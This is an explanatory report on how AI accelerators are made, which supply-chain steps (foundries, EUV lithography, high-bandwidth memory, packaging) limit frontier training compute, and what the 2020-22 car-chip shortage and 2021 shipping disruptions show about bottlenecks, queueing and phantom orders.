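# Supply-Chain Chokepoints in Advanced Chipmaking and Who Can Train Frontier AI Models

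## How an AI chip is made and what a training run needs

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers make one in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Few companies can pay for such a run, and chip supply is also a constraint. Several steps in the supply chain are each carried out by only one to three firms, so a small number of factories in a few countries limit how much frontier training the world can do. Governments have taken an interest in those factories for this reason, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

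### What a training run consumes

Compute means computing capacity. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP, short for floating-point operation. These operations run on AI accelerators, which are chip packages built for the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic splits easily into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best-known accelerators. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job.

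Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a report from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts the speed of one A100 at around 3×10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform about 6×10^25 operations (FLOP). The true total was lower because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

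Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP on hardware equal to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the generation after the A100. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though newer models may well have used more compute. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

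Developers can meet part of that growth by running their chips for longer. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months stops making economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake it. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, bigger runs will require better chips or more of them.

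### From design to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon in the United States, or at Huawei in China, begin designing an accelerator by deciding what it should do. They then describe its logic in code, simulate it, and turn the result into a physical layout. They use electronic design automation software, a market led by two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which Lin wrote for Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, puts the American share of such software at 96 per cent, on data from around 2021. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, mostly from American firms and from Arm in Britain. The whole design process takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explainer by Grunewald and Phenicie.

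Most of these companies own no factory. They send their design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, pioneered this business, according to Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). It designs no chips of its own, so it does not compete with its customers. TSMC makes nearly all the accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Its main rivals in advanced manufacturing are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Huawei lost access to TSMC under US export controls and relies on a separate manufacturing chain, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

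Each design is made for one node, which is a generation of manufacturing process. Node names (5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm) once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now only labels. A smaller number means that more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit into a given area. The leading accelerators of 2024 and 2025 used TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm families, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. TSMC began 2 nm production at the end of 2025. Before design work starts, the foundry gives the customer a kit of rules for the chosen node. These rules differ between foundries, so a customer who changes supplier has to redo a good deal of work. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* in July 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, estimated that it takes about five years to go from studying a new technology and running test chips to full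 production.

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of extremely pure silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips. Specialist firms grow the silicon as crystals in furnaces, then slice, polish and clean it. The two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. Other firms turn the designer's layout into photomasks, plates that work like stencils. By Lin's figures, Japanese and American suppliers had more than 90% of the market for advanced photomasks. TSMC also makes masks itself.

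Inside a chip factory, or fab, machines build up the circuits layer by layer across the whole wafer at once. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. A second machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the photomask's pattern onto it in ultraviolet light. Developing the coating opens gaps in it. An etching tool then cuts into the film through the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining coating. Between rounds, other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and look for defects. The early rounds form the transistors, and the later ones form the metal wiring between them. Grunewald and Phenicie put the number of steps in the hundreds, while Hamamoto, of the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, puts it at up to 1,400 for the latest AI chips.

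The tools come from a short list of companies:

- **Lithography:** ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest layers. It depends in turn on optics from Carl Zeiss and laser amplifiers from Trumpf, both German. For older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines there is a second supplier, Nikon of Japan.
- **Coating:** Tokyo Electron and Screen, both Japanese, make nearly all the machines that apply the light-sensitive layer.
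- **Deposition and etching:** Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply most of the equipment.

A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit in a grid. Each copy is called a die, and a saw cuts the dies apart after a first round of tests. Yield is the share of dies that work. If a wafer has room for 60 dies and defects ruin 15, the yield is 75 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would give the designer nine more chips from the same wafer without any new machinery. Large dies suffer more from defects than small ones because a speck of dust spoils a bigger piece of the wafer, and accelerator dies are among the largest in production. Epoch AI assumes that each wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies.

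Ordinary memory would supply data to the die too slowly, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks closely enough to work as one unit. TSMC also does most of this work for accelerators, using a process it calls CoWoS. Two other Taiwanese companies, ASE and SPIL, offer advanced packaging too, and Intel has a rival process called EMIB. Packaging mistakes are costly because they can ruin the attached die and memory along with the package. The finished package then goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

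Manufacturers, among them Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan, then mount the accelerators on circuit boards, fit the boards into servers and stack the servers in racks. Maremonti notes that Taiwan's exports rose by 35 per cent in 2025, with much of the increase in data processing machines, chips and related parts. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and needs liquid cooling. Data-centre operators connect rows of such racks with fast networks so that tens of thousands of accelerators can share one training run. Microsoft, Meta and xAI mainly install Nvidia's GPUs, while Google and Amazon also install chips of their own design, according to Epoch AI.

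### From order to output

Even if every factory involved had spare capacity, turning a new order for accelerators into working machines would take most of a year. Public figures for the individual stages are rough. Hamamoto's figure of three months for fabrication is a round industry number, and the figure for the last stage is based on an assumption in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of how fast such sites grow.

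| Stage | Rough time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer to finished wafer | 3 months | Hamamoto |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 1 to 4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Packaging, assembly and final testing | 8 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Sale to operation in a data centre | 3 months | *Largest AI Data Center* |

That adds up to a little over eight months. Memory makers work in parallel, and their stacks must be ready when packaging begins.

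A new factory takes far longer. Wei told analysts in April 2026, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or reach full output. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by that month but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. Some projects move faster. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced a further 3 nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production set for the first half of 2028. That is less than two years, but TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan and has made 3 nm chips since 2022, and preparations may have begun before the announcement. TSMC now allows five to seven years to develop a wholly new node, build the capacity and ramp it up.

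Spending today therefore does little to increase chip supply in the near term. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Wei had earlier cautioned that the year's investment would add little to output in 2026 and only marginally more in 2027. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. Data centres are faster to build than fabs. A large one takes around two years, and xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus site in 122 days.

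Each year's supply of accelerators therefore depends heavily on what a few companies decided several years earlier, and the step with the least spare capacity is the bottleneck that limits the rest. The bottleneck changes over time. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory after that, and that advanced chip fabrication is likely to tighten over the next few years. By July 2026, Wei was describing TSMC's packaging capacity as so tight that it limited customers' growth.

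Whoever controls a chokepoint, a step that others cannot replace or bypass soon enough, can shut out a particular buyer. A shortage alone does not give anyone that power, and a chokepoint may have spare capacity. Determining who can train frontier models, and whether governments can influence this, therefore requires knowing which steps limit the output of accelerators, which steps someone could close, and who would still get chips if they did.

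## Bottlenecks and demand surges

Eliyahu Goldratt, the management writer who popularised the idea of the bottleneck in factories, defined it as any resource with less capacity than the demand on it, according to a glossary from the publisher McGraw Hill. This definition is broader than the one step that limits a whole supply chain. A chain can have several bottlenecks at once, although only the tightest sets its output.

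### The tightest step

Suppose that in a given month the foundry can make processor dies for 120 accelerators, memory makers can supply stacks for 100, and packaging lines can join the parts for 80. Output is then 80 accelerators, however many customers want. As a formula, where each capacity is counted in finished accelerators and demand is high enough to use it:

output = min(logic, memory, packaging) = min(120, 100, 80) = 80

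If the packaging firm expands its capacity by half, from 80 to 120, accelerator output rises by only 25 per cent, to 100, because memory supply becomes the limit. Adding die capacity would not raise output either before or after the expansion. Epoch AI's estimate that the accelerator bottleneck moved from packaging to memory fits this pattern.

Steps with spare capacity have to stand idle part of the time. According to training material from the accountancy body ACCA, pushing more work into a system than its bottleneck can absorb only lengthens lead times and builds up half-finished goods. In the first month of the example, a foundry running at full capacity would leave dies for 40 accelerators in storage. Such stocks can hide a bottleneck until firms further down the chain use them up.

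### Waiting before capacity runs out

Delays begin well before a step reaches full capacity, because jobs arrive unevenly and machines break down. Time a machine spends idle can't be saved for a batch of jobs that arrives the next morning.

Queueing theory quantifies this. TU Eindhoven's *The M/M/1 system* describes the theory's simplest model, in which one machine handles jobs in order of arrival. Jobs arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Processing times follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few very long ones), and the queue can grow to any length. Let u be utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy, which must be below 1. Let s be the average processing time and W the average wait before processing starts.

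A new job has to wait for all the jobs already there, and each takes s on average. The number already there is, on average, the arrival rate (u/s) multiplied by the time each job spends at the machine (W + s). Therefore:

W = s × (u/s) × (W + s) = u(W + s), which gives W = s × u/(1 − u)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* gives the average wait before processing as su/(1 − u), where s is the average processing time and u is utilisation. The total time in the system, including processing, is s/(1 − u). For a one-hour job, the average wait is one hour at 50 per cent utilisation, four hours at 80 per cent, nine at 90 and nineteen at 95. Going from 90 to 95 per cent increases output by less than 6 per cent but more than doubles the wait. Once orders exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. A plant that can fill 100 orders a month and receives 110 adds ten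 orders to its backlog each month until the surge ends.

Most of these assumptions don't hold in real fabs, which run many machines in parallel and send each wafer back to the same kinds of machine repeatedly. Keith, Anvar and Arturo (2024), in *Comparison Study to Evaluate the Relationship Between Equipment Uptime Variability Metrics*, simulated groups of five to twenty identical tools at 80 per cent utilisation. With twenty tools and short breakdowns, wafers took about 2.5 times their processing time to get through. With five tools and rare but long breakdowns, they took 27 times. The simplest queue model predicts five times, so it is a better guide to how delay rises with utilisation than to the delay in any particular fab. A model fitted to one plant can be much more accurate. *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* reports predictions within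 about 10 per cent of what a real fab achieved.

Wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, followed 22 batches through a Seagate fab over two months in the summer of 2025. The batches spent 20 per cent of their time in processing and 29 per cent in queues, and the rest went to holds, transport, rework and other delays. During the study, the worst bottleneck moved from deposition to inspection. According to McKinsey's *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage*, many in the industry treat about 90 per cent utilisation as full because lead times lengthen disproportionately beyond it.

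### Why supply is slow to follow

Once spare capacity is used up, only new capacity or lower demand will shorten the queue. McKinsey estimates that an established chip can take more than four months to make. Moving its production to another site usually adds six months, even if that site already exists, and switching foundries typically adds a year or more. Building a new fab takes even longer, as TSMC's construction times show.

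Keeping spare capacity for surges would be extremely expensive for chipmakers. Keith and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge fab at $20 billion to $40 billion or more over its first ten years. Most of that goes on tools, which owners run round the clock to recover the cost. Full plants are also more profitable. *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) attributes a rise of 7.1 percentage points in TSMC's gross margin in 2020 mainly to high utilisation and lower costs.

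### Rationing and phantom orders

A supplier with more orders than it can fill often gives each customer the same fraction of what it ordered. Suppose two buyers need 100 chips each and the supplier has only 100. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33, which gives the second buyer a reason to order 200 as well. Each then gets 50 again, but the supplier has orders for 400 chips when the buyers need only 200.

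*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls these inflated requests phantom orders. On several occasions in the 1980s, computer companies that feared a memory-chip shortage placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the others. Hewlett-Packard later rationed its LaserJet III printer and could not tell how much of the surge in orders was genuine. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders. Excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

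Lee and colleagues list rationing as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the variation grows with each step away from the final customer. Procter & Gamble noticed that babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied considerably and the company's own orders for materials varied more. Two of the other causes are ordering in large batches and stocking up when prices are low.

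The fourth cause is forecasting from customers' orders. A retailer whose sales jump will replace what it sold and order extra to cover the higher sales it expects until the next delivery arrives. The longer the lead time, the larger the extra order. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), by the same three researchers, proves this for demand that partly carries over from one period to the next. If half of any departure from normal demand carries over, the paper's formula gives a variance of orders 1.75 times that of sales when delivery is immediate, and about 2.9 times when it takes four periods.

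John Sterman had earlier attributed such swings to mistakes by players in experiments with a simulated beer supply chain. Lee and colleagues showed that buyers who make no mistakes can also cause them, so preventing the swings depends more on changing the rules buyers order under than on keeping buyers calm. General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard allocated scarce products by past sales, so that buyers gained nothing by padding their orders, though this method also favours established customers over new ones. Some contracts let buyers revise a forecast by up to 30 per cent, then by up to 15 per cent, before it becomes binding.

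### The car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

In the early months of the pandemic, car sales fell by as much as 80 per cent in Europe and nearly 50 per cent in the United States, and carmakers cut their chip orders sharply. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home bought computers and network equipment, and the makers of those products took up the freed chipmaking capacity. TSMC's automotive customers were still reducing their orders in the third quarter of 2020. When their demand suddenly rebounded in the fourth, other customers had already filled many of TSMC's production lines.

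Carmakers were in a weak position to ask for priority. Chips for cars made up 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue that quarter, against 51 per cent for smartphones. McKinsey notes that carmakers' binding commitments also ran for only a few weeks or months, while other industries often signed take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it takes the chips.

The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, based on more than 150 responses from chipmakers and their customers, reports that fabs ran at more than 90 per cent utilisation from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. For the chips that buyers found hardest to get, median demand in 2021 was as much as 17 per cent higher than in 2019, and median stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five.

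An increase of 17 per cent can cause long delays because waiting times rise steeply as a plant nears full capacity. A plant at 80 per cent utilisation that takes on 17 per cent more work runs at almost 94 per cent, and in the simplest queue the average wait rises from 4 to about 15 times the processing time. Actual lead times went from three or four months to a year or longer, according to *The semiconductor shortage is - mostly - over for the auto industry* (S&P Global Mobility, 2023).

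The tightest-step rule also applied to cars. An average car contained about $500 worth of chips in 2020, and carmakers could not finish a car if one chip was missing. S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The US Department of Commerce put the 2021 shortfall at nearly 8 million cars and cited analysts' estimates of more than $210 billion in lost revenue, or roughly $26,000 a car. The Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022) gives a much larger figure, 35 million vehicles over three years, but it compares output with the 2019 pace and so includes the pandemic's other effects.

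The Chicago Fed calls the usual explanation for the shortage, cancelled orders, accurate but incomplete. Cold weather in Texas, drought in Taiwan and a fire at a supplier in Japan all disrupted chipmaking, while container shipping was also in difficulty. Returning the lost capacity to carmakers would not have been enough, because the number of chips in an average car had doubled between 2017 and 2021. Most of those chips came from older manufacturing processes, where capacity was growing by 2 per cent a year, against more than 10 per cent for the industry as a whole.

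The contribution of phantom orders is harder to establish. According to McKinsey, chipmakers and parts suppliers complained that over-ordering had obscured real demand. Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the Commerce survey found no evidence of hoarding. Both can be true, because a phantom order adds to the supplier's backlog but not to the buyer's stock. Some electronics makers did stockpile because they feared losing access to chip factories amid geopolitical tension. McKinsey estimates that this raised demand for wireless chips by 5 to 10 per cent, an amount equal to a third of all chip sales to carmakers.

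The chip shortage eased unevenly. By July 2023, demand from phone and PC makers had cooled and some chipmakers had shifted capacity to automotive chips, but several types of chip were still scarce. The Chicago Fed had warned in October 2022 that the rush of investment might lead to oversupply.

### Building too little or too much

A chipmaker loses sales if it builds too little capacity and pays for idle machines if it builds too much. Lee and colleagues use the newsvendor problem, a standard model of this kind of choice in which a seller must set a quantity before knowing demand. If each unit short costs p and each excess unit costs h, the best quantity is the one with a p/(p + h) probability of exceeding demand.

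The same arithmetic applies to a fab. Suppose that a unit of idle capacity costs three times as much as the profit on a missed order. The ratio is then 1/4, and the chipmaker does best with a capacity that demand will exceed three times out of four, so frequent shortages would result from a sensible decision.

They would be less sensible for the customers. The chipmaker's p includes its own lost profit but none of the $26,000 that a carmaker loses for lack of a chip, so customers would like more capacity than the chipmaker will build at its own risk. Phantom orders widen this gap, because a supplier that has been misled by them before may distrust genuine orders too. Customers can narrow the gap by accepting some of the risk, through take-or-pay contracts or by investing in the capacity themselves. Ford announced a partnership with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries after the shortage began, and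 General Motors announced similar arrangements with seven chip producers.

### What high prices can and cannot cure

Economists would object to much of this on the grounds that a shortage lasts only while prices are too low. Higher prices push out less urgent buyers and make new capacity worth building. They also make phantom orders expensive, unless buyers can cancel for free.

The objection is largely right over several years, because investment can add capacity. The chip industry had never invested more than $115 billion in a year before 2021, and the Commerce Department cited a forecast of close to $150 billion for that year. Over a few months, though, output is nearly fixed, and higher prices mainly change who gets it. Used-car prices in the United States rose 37 per cent in 2021, according to *Commerce Dept survey uncovers 'alarming' chip shortages in the US* (2022), but the shortage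 continued. Carmakers put their scarce chips into their highest-margin models, which made better use of the chips but did not increase the supply. McKinsey suggests paying extra to speed up wafers, but only for volumes below 5 per cent of production.

Chipmakers considered raising prices in early 2021, as CENS's *All-Around Chip Shortage Impacts Auto and Semiconductor Sectors* reported, but they also rationed capacity among customers. That January, Taiwan's economy minister met executives from TSMC and other chipmakers and said the companies were willing to give carmakers priority. TSMC announced that it was reallocating wafer capacity to car chips, according to Engadget's *TSMC ramps up auto chip production as carmakers wrestle with shortages*.

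A supplier may turn down the highest bid for several reasons. Long-term contracts may already fix the price. A customer that has designed its chips around one foundry's process is likely to keep buying for years, and may be worth more than a short-term gain from higher prices. TSMC lists keeping customers' trust among the four principles behind its investment decisions. Governments also watch for profiteering, and the Commerce Department said in its survey results that it would look into claims of unusually high prices. When a supplier allocates scarce chips for reasons like these, a buyer's history with the supplier and support from a government can matter as much as how much the buyer offers to pay.

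## What the 2021 shipping disruptions show

In 2021, while carmakers were short of chips, importers faced a sudden route closure and a port bottleneck, which people often treat as one story about fragile supply chains. The closure came in March, when a grounded ship, the Ever Given, blocked the Suez Canal for six days. The bottleneck was at Los Angeles and Long Beach, where ships queued for 25 months, from October 2020 to November 2022, even though both ports stayed open and handled record amounts of cargo.

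### Six days at Suez

The Ever Given is 400 metres long and can carry the equivalent of about 20,000 twenty-foot containers. On the morning of 23 March, it was heading north through a single-lane stretch of the Suez Canal when the wind rose, with gusts of up to 40 knots. The Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report* (2023) attributes the grounding to the wind and to how the ship was handled from the bridge. The canal's pilots had not asked for tugs. They ordered hard rudder turns when they should have given a course to steer, and they let the ship reach 12 to 13 knots where the limit was 8.64. At that speed, the flow of water between the hull and the nearby bank helped to swing the ship round.

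More than 230 ships were waiting by 25 March and 429 by 29 March, when salvage crews freed the Ever Given. MarineLink's *Suez Canal* (2021) gives the canal authority's slightly lower count of 422, the last of which passed through on 3 April. The canal normally takes about fifty ships a day, so it must have run well above its usual rate to clear the queue in five days. Some ships sailed around Africa instead of waiting, which added up to 7,000 miles to the voyage, according to UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport 2021* (2021), an annual survey by the United Nations trade and development body.

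A longer closure would have cost more, but perhaps less than expected. *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions* (Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek, 2026) simulated 35,954 ships moving among 1,651 ports. The model selects each ship's next port based on past patterns and reroutes the ship if a passage closes. In a test against the Ever Given blockage, the predicted changes in arrivals at each port had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes, a fair match but far from exact.

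In the simulations, a longer closure barely worsens the worst single day, because ships take the detour once they meet the obstacle. Losses still accumulate, because ships on longer routes also arrive late at every later port. Each extra day of a Suez closure reduces worldwide ship arrivals by about 3 per cent of a normal day's total. At that rate, a month's closure would lose a little less than one normal day's arrivals.

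### A surge at Los Angeles and Long Beach

Shippers had no such detour around a general shortage of capacity. Container lines cancelled more than 1,000 sailings in the first half of 2020, according to the *Fact Finding Investigation 29 Final Report* (2022), from a two-year inquiry by the Federal Maritime Commission, the US shipping regulator. By that summer, American demand for imports was soaring. Like the carmakers that cancelled chip orders, the carriers had cut capacity shortly before they needed it.

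Normally, at most one container ship waits at anchor off Los Angeles and Long Beach, the head of the local vessel-tracking service told Marketplace (*Ship backlog at Southern California's ports eases*, 2022). By January 2022 the backlog had reached 109 ships, according to the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers at the ports. Yet both ports handled record volumes in 2021. Los Angeles processed about 10.7 million TEU, 13 per cent above its previous record (Port of Los Angeles, 2022). Long Beach handled almost 9.4 million, 15.7 per cent above the record it had set a year earlier (FreightWaves, *Port of Long Beach smashes annual record despite December ‘speed bump’*).

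Global container trade grew by 11 per cent in 2021 while the fleet grew by 4.5 per cent, according to UNCTAD's *Freight Rates and Transport Costs*. Disruptions widened the gap, at times cutting the fleet's effective capacity by more than 15 per cent, because waiting ships could not carry their next loads. Average delays between the Far East and North America rose from two days in early 2020 to twelve in late 2021.

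Delays of that size reduce how much cargo a ship can carry in a year, even if it stays in service. If a round trip across the Pacific takes 42 days, including two days of delay, a ship can complete about 8.7 trips a year. If the delay rises to twelve days, the trip takes 52 days and the ship completes about 7, so the carrier loses 19 per cent of the ship's annual capacity.

Carriers tried to make up the loss by sending more ships, and capacity between the Far East and North America grew by 31 per cent in the year to July 2021. By the tightest-step rule, extra ships could not get more goods into shops once the terminals were the limit. They also made the congestion worse, because a terminal needs free space to operate. In *How logjams at LA's ports highlighted the global supply chain crisis*, Henry recounts what Ryan Petersen, founder of the logistics company Flexport, saw from a rented boat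 in October 2021. More than 70 ships with about 500,000 containers were waiting because the terminals had no room for the containers. The docks were so crowded that truckers couldn't return empty containers and collect full ones, so the full ones stayed and took up the space the next ship needed.

The Shanghai Containerized Freight Index, which tracks the price of shipping from Shanghai at short notice, rose from 898 points in December 2019 to 2,455 a year later and nearly 5,000 in December 2021. Carriers moved about as much cargo in 2021 as in 2020, but their operating profit came to around $240 billion. Maersk's volume grew by 3.6 per cent and its operating profit by about 370 per cent.

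High prices on the busiest routes led carriers to move ships and empty containers there from routes that had seen no surge in demand. Between July 2020 and July 2021, average capacity serving Africa fell by 6.5 per cent, and UNCTAD records that the price of sending a container there from China roughly doubled, to between $4,000 and $5,000 per TEU. Carriers also skipped ports in Oceania.

### How much of the price rise came from congestion

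Shipping shortages and strong demand occurred at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to inflation. Bai, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2025) tried to separate their effects in *The Causal Effects of Global Supply Chain Disruptions on Macroeconomic Outcomes*, using ships' tracking signals from January 2016 to March 2025.

Ships above 300 gross tons on international voyages have to broadcast their position, speed and heading. The researchers' algorithm first finds the spots in a port where many ships stop. If the ships there point the same way, it classifies the spot as a berth, where ships load and unload. If they point in all directions, it is an anchorage, where ships swing freely while they wait. A ship that stops at an anchorage before reaching a berth counts as delayed. The congestion index is the share of delayed visits at the world's 50 largest container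 ports:

congestion index = delayed ship visits / all ship visits

The index rose from 28 per cent to a peak of 37 per cent in June 2021, and the average delay rose from 6 to 14 hours. That average is much shorter than the twelve-day delays on the Pacific, but it covers ports with very different queues. In June 2022 ships waited an average of 186 hours at Savannah, Georgia, and almost no time at Shanghai. Delays also add up, since most shipments call at several ports on the way.

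To identify causes, the researchers built an economic model in which producers and retailers have to find each other and pay to move the goods. It predicts different patterns for three kinds of bad news:

| Event | Consumer spending | Prices | Spare factory capacity | Orders relative to spare capacity | Port congestion in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | Falls | Fall | Rises | Fall | No change |
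| Lost production capacity | Falls | Rise | Falls | Rise | No change |
| Supply-chain disruption | Falls | Rise | Rises | Fall | Rises |

A factory fire and a blocked port both make goods scarcer and more expensive, but they have opposite effects on spare capacity. A fire leaves the remaining factories with less of it, while a blocked port increases it because factories that could produce more can't get their goods to buyers. The entries for congestion are based on how container lines operate. The lines usually revise schedules only every three to six months, and the voyage from Shanghai to Los Angeles takes about 28 days, so a jump in orders cannot fill an anchorage within the month.

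Using these rules, Bai and colleagues found that supply-chain disruptions contributed most to the surge in US inflation from 2021 to mid-2022. Demand also pushed prices up, but by less.

Others put demand first. Rebecca Dye, who led the US inquiry, said in a Federal Maritime Commission statement that American consumer demand had "overwhelmed the supply of vessel capacity" and that congestion constrained that capacity further. Dye was explaining freight rates, whereas Bai and colleagues were explaining consumer prices, so both accounts can be right. Ferrante, Graves and Iacoviello have studied how prices rise when spending shifts from one sector to another, as it did from services to goods during the pandemic. In a separate analysis of goods prices that allowed for such a shift, Bai and colleagues found that the shift and supply-chain disruption were both main causes of the increase.

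Their main result also depends on how they measure congestion. When they replaced their index with others, such as one based on the cost of chartering ships, they attributed more of the variation in prices to demand and little to supply chains. They argue that their own index is more accurate because it measures ships waiting rather than prices, which respond to many things. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the first-month rule does not cover later months. A demand surge can fill the ports after two or three months, and they then rely on the statistical model to trace the congestion back to its origin. Supply-chain shocks explain only 15 to 21 per cent of the unexpected variation in the index itself, and demand and production capacity explain little, so most of that variation has no identified cause.

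The timing also differs between versions of the study. *Supply Chain Disruptions and Pandemic-Era Inflation* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, reports that lost production capacity had overtaken supply chains as the main driver by 2022. In both versions, supply chains were the main driver in 2021. It seems safest to conclude that congestion had a large effect of its own that year, and that the surge in demand helped cause the congestion.

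### How the queues cleared

The Shanghai index peaked at 5,067 points in January 2022, and container freight rates began to fall in March. UNCTAD attributes the fall mainly to slower demand and lockdowns in China, compounded by the war in Ukraine. It estimated that container trade would grow by only 1.2 per cent in 2022 and the fleet by 3.7 per cent, whereas trade had grown faster than the fleet the year before. By September 2022 the cost of shipping a container from China to the United States had dropped below $4,000, and fewer than ten ships were waiting off Los Angeles and Long Beach.

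New ships helped less than the number of orders might suggest. In early 2021 carriers ordered more container ships than at any time in the previous two decades, and the order book grew by 121 per cent over the year. But the fleet grew by only 3.7 per cent in 2022, so most of those ships had not yet arrived when shipping prices fell. Curtis's *How did the Port of Los Angeles go from boom to bust* links the end of the queue to an economic slowdown in which retailers with full warehouses were cutting their prices.

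Changes at the ports also contributed. The two ports threatened to charge for containers left too long on the docks, and such cargo fell by 68 per cent even though they kept postponing the charge, according to S&P Global. A new queueing system let ships wait farther out at sea or slow down on the way. On 9 February 2022, 78 ships were still in the queue but only four were at anchor nearby, so the number of ships visible from shore had fallen much more than the backlog. When port and shipping organisations declared the backlog over that November, the head of the tracking service credited ample labour and carriers that chose to arrive later, according to Supply Chain Dive. Bai and colleagues' index of worldwide congestion did not return to its usual level until mid-2023.

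### Where the comparison with chips holds

A surge in demand can cause a severe shortage even when no route is closed, as chipmakers' customers also found in 2021. But cargo is easier to reroute than chip production. A container fits on almost any container ship and can land at many ports. UNCTAD described Los Angeles and Long Beach as gateways that carriers could not circumvent, but many importers did divert cargo to the East Coast, and Savannah had its busiest January on record in 2022. Chip designers have no comparable alternative, since switching foundries typically takes a year or more and only one company makes EUV machines.

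Chipmakers would also recover from a short stoppage more slowly than the Suez Canal did. The canal cleared its queue in days because it could take far more ships than usual. A fab running at 95 per cent of capacity has only 5 per cent left for catching up, so it would need almost four months to make up six lost days of production. A blocked shipment leaves a shop without goods, but an AI company that stops receiving accelerators can still use those it has, although it would fall behind its rivals over time.

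Carriers could add capacity to a busy route within months by moving existing ships. MSC, one of the largest lines, bought more than 140 ships, and some bulk carriers transported containers. TSMC's conversion of older tools is similar but smaller in scale, and there is no stock of idle leading-edge fabs to buy or charter. In both industries, buyers pay higher prices during a shortage until new investment can relieve it, and that investment may arrive after demand has cooled.

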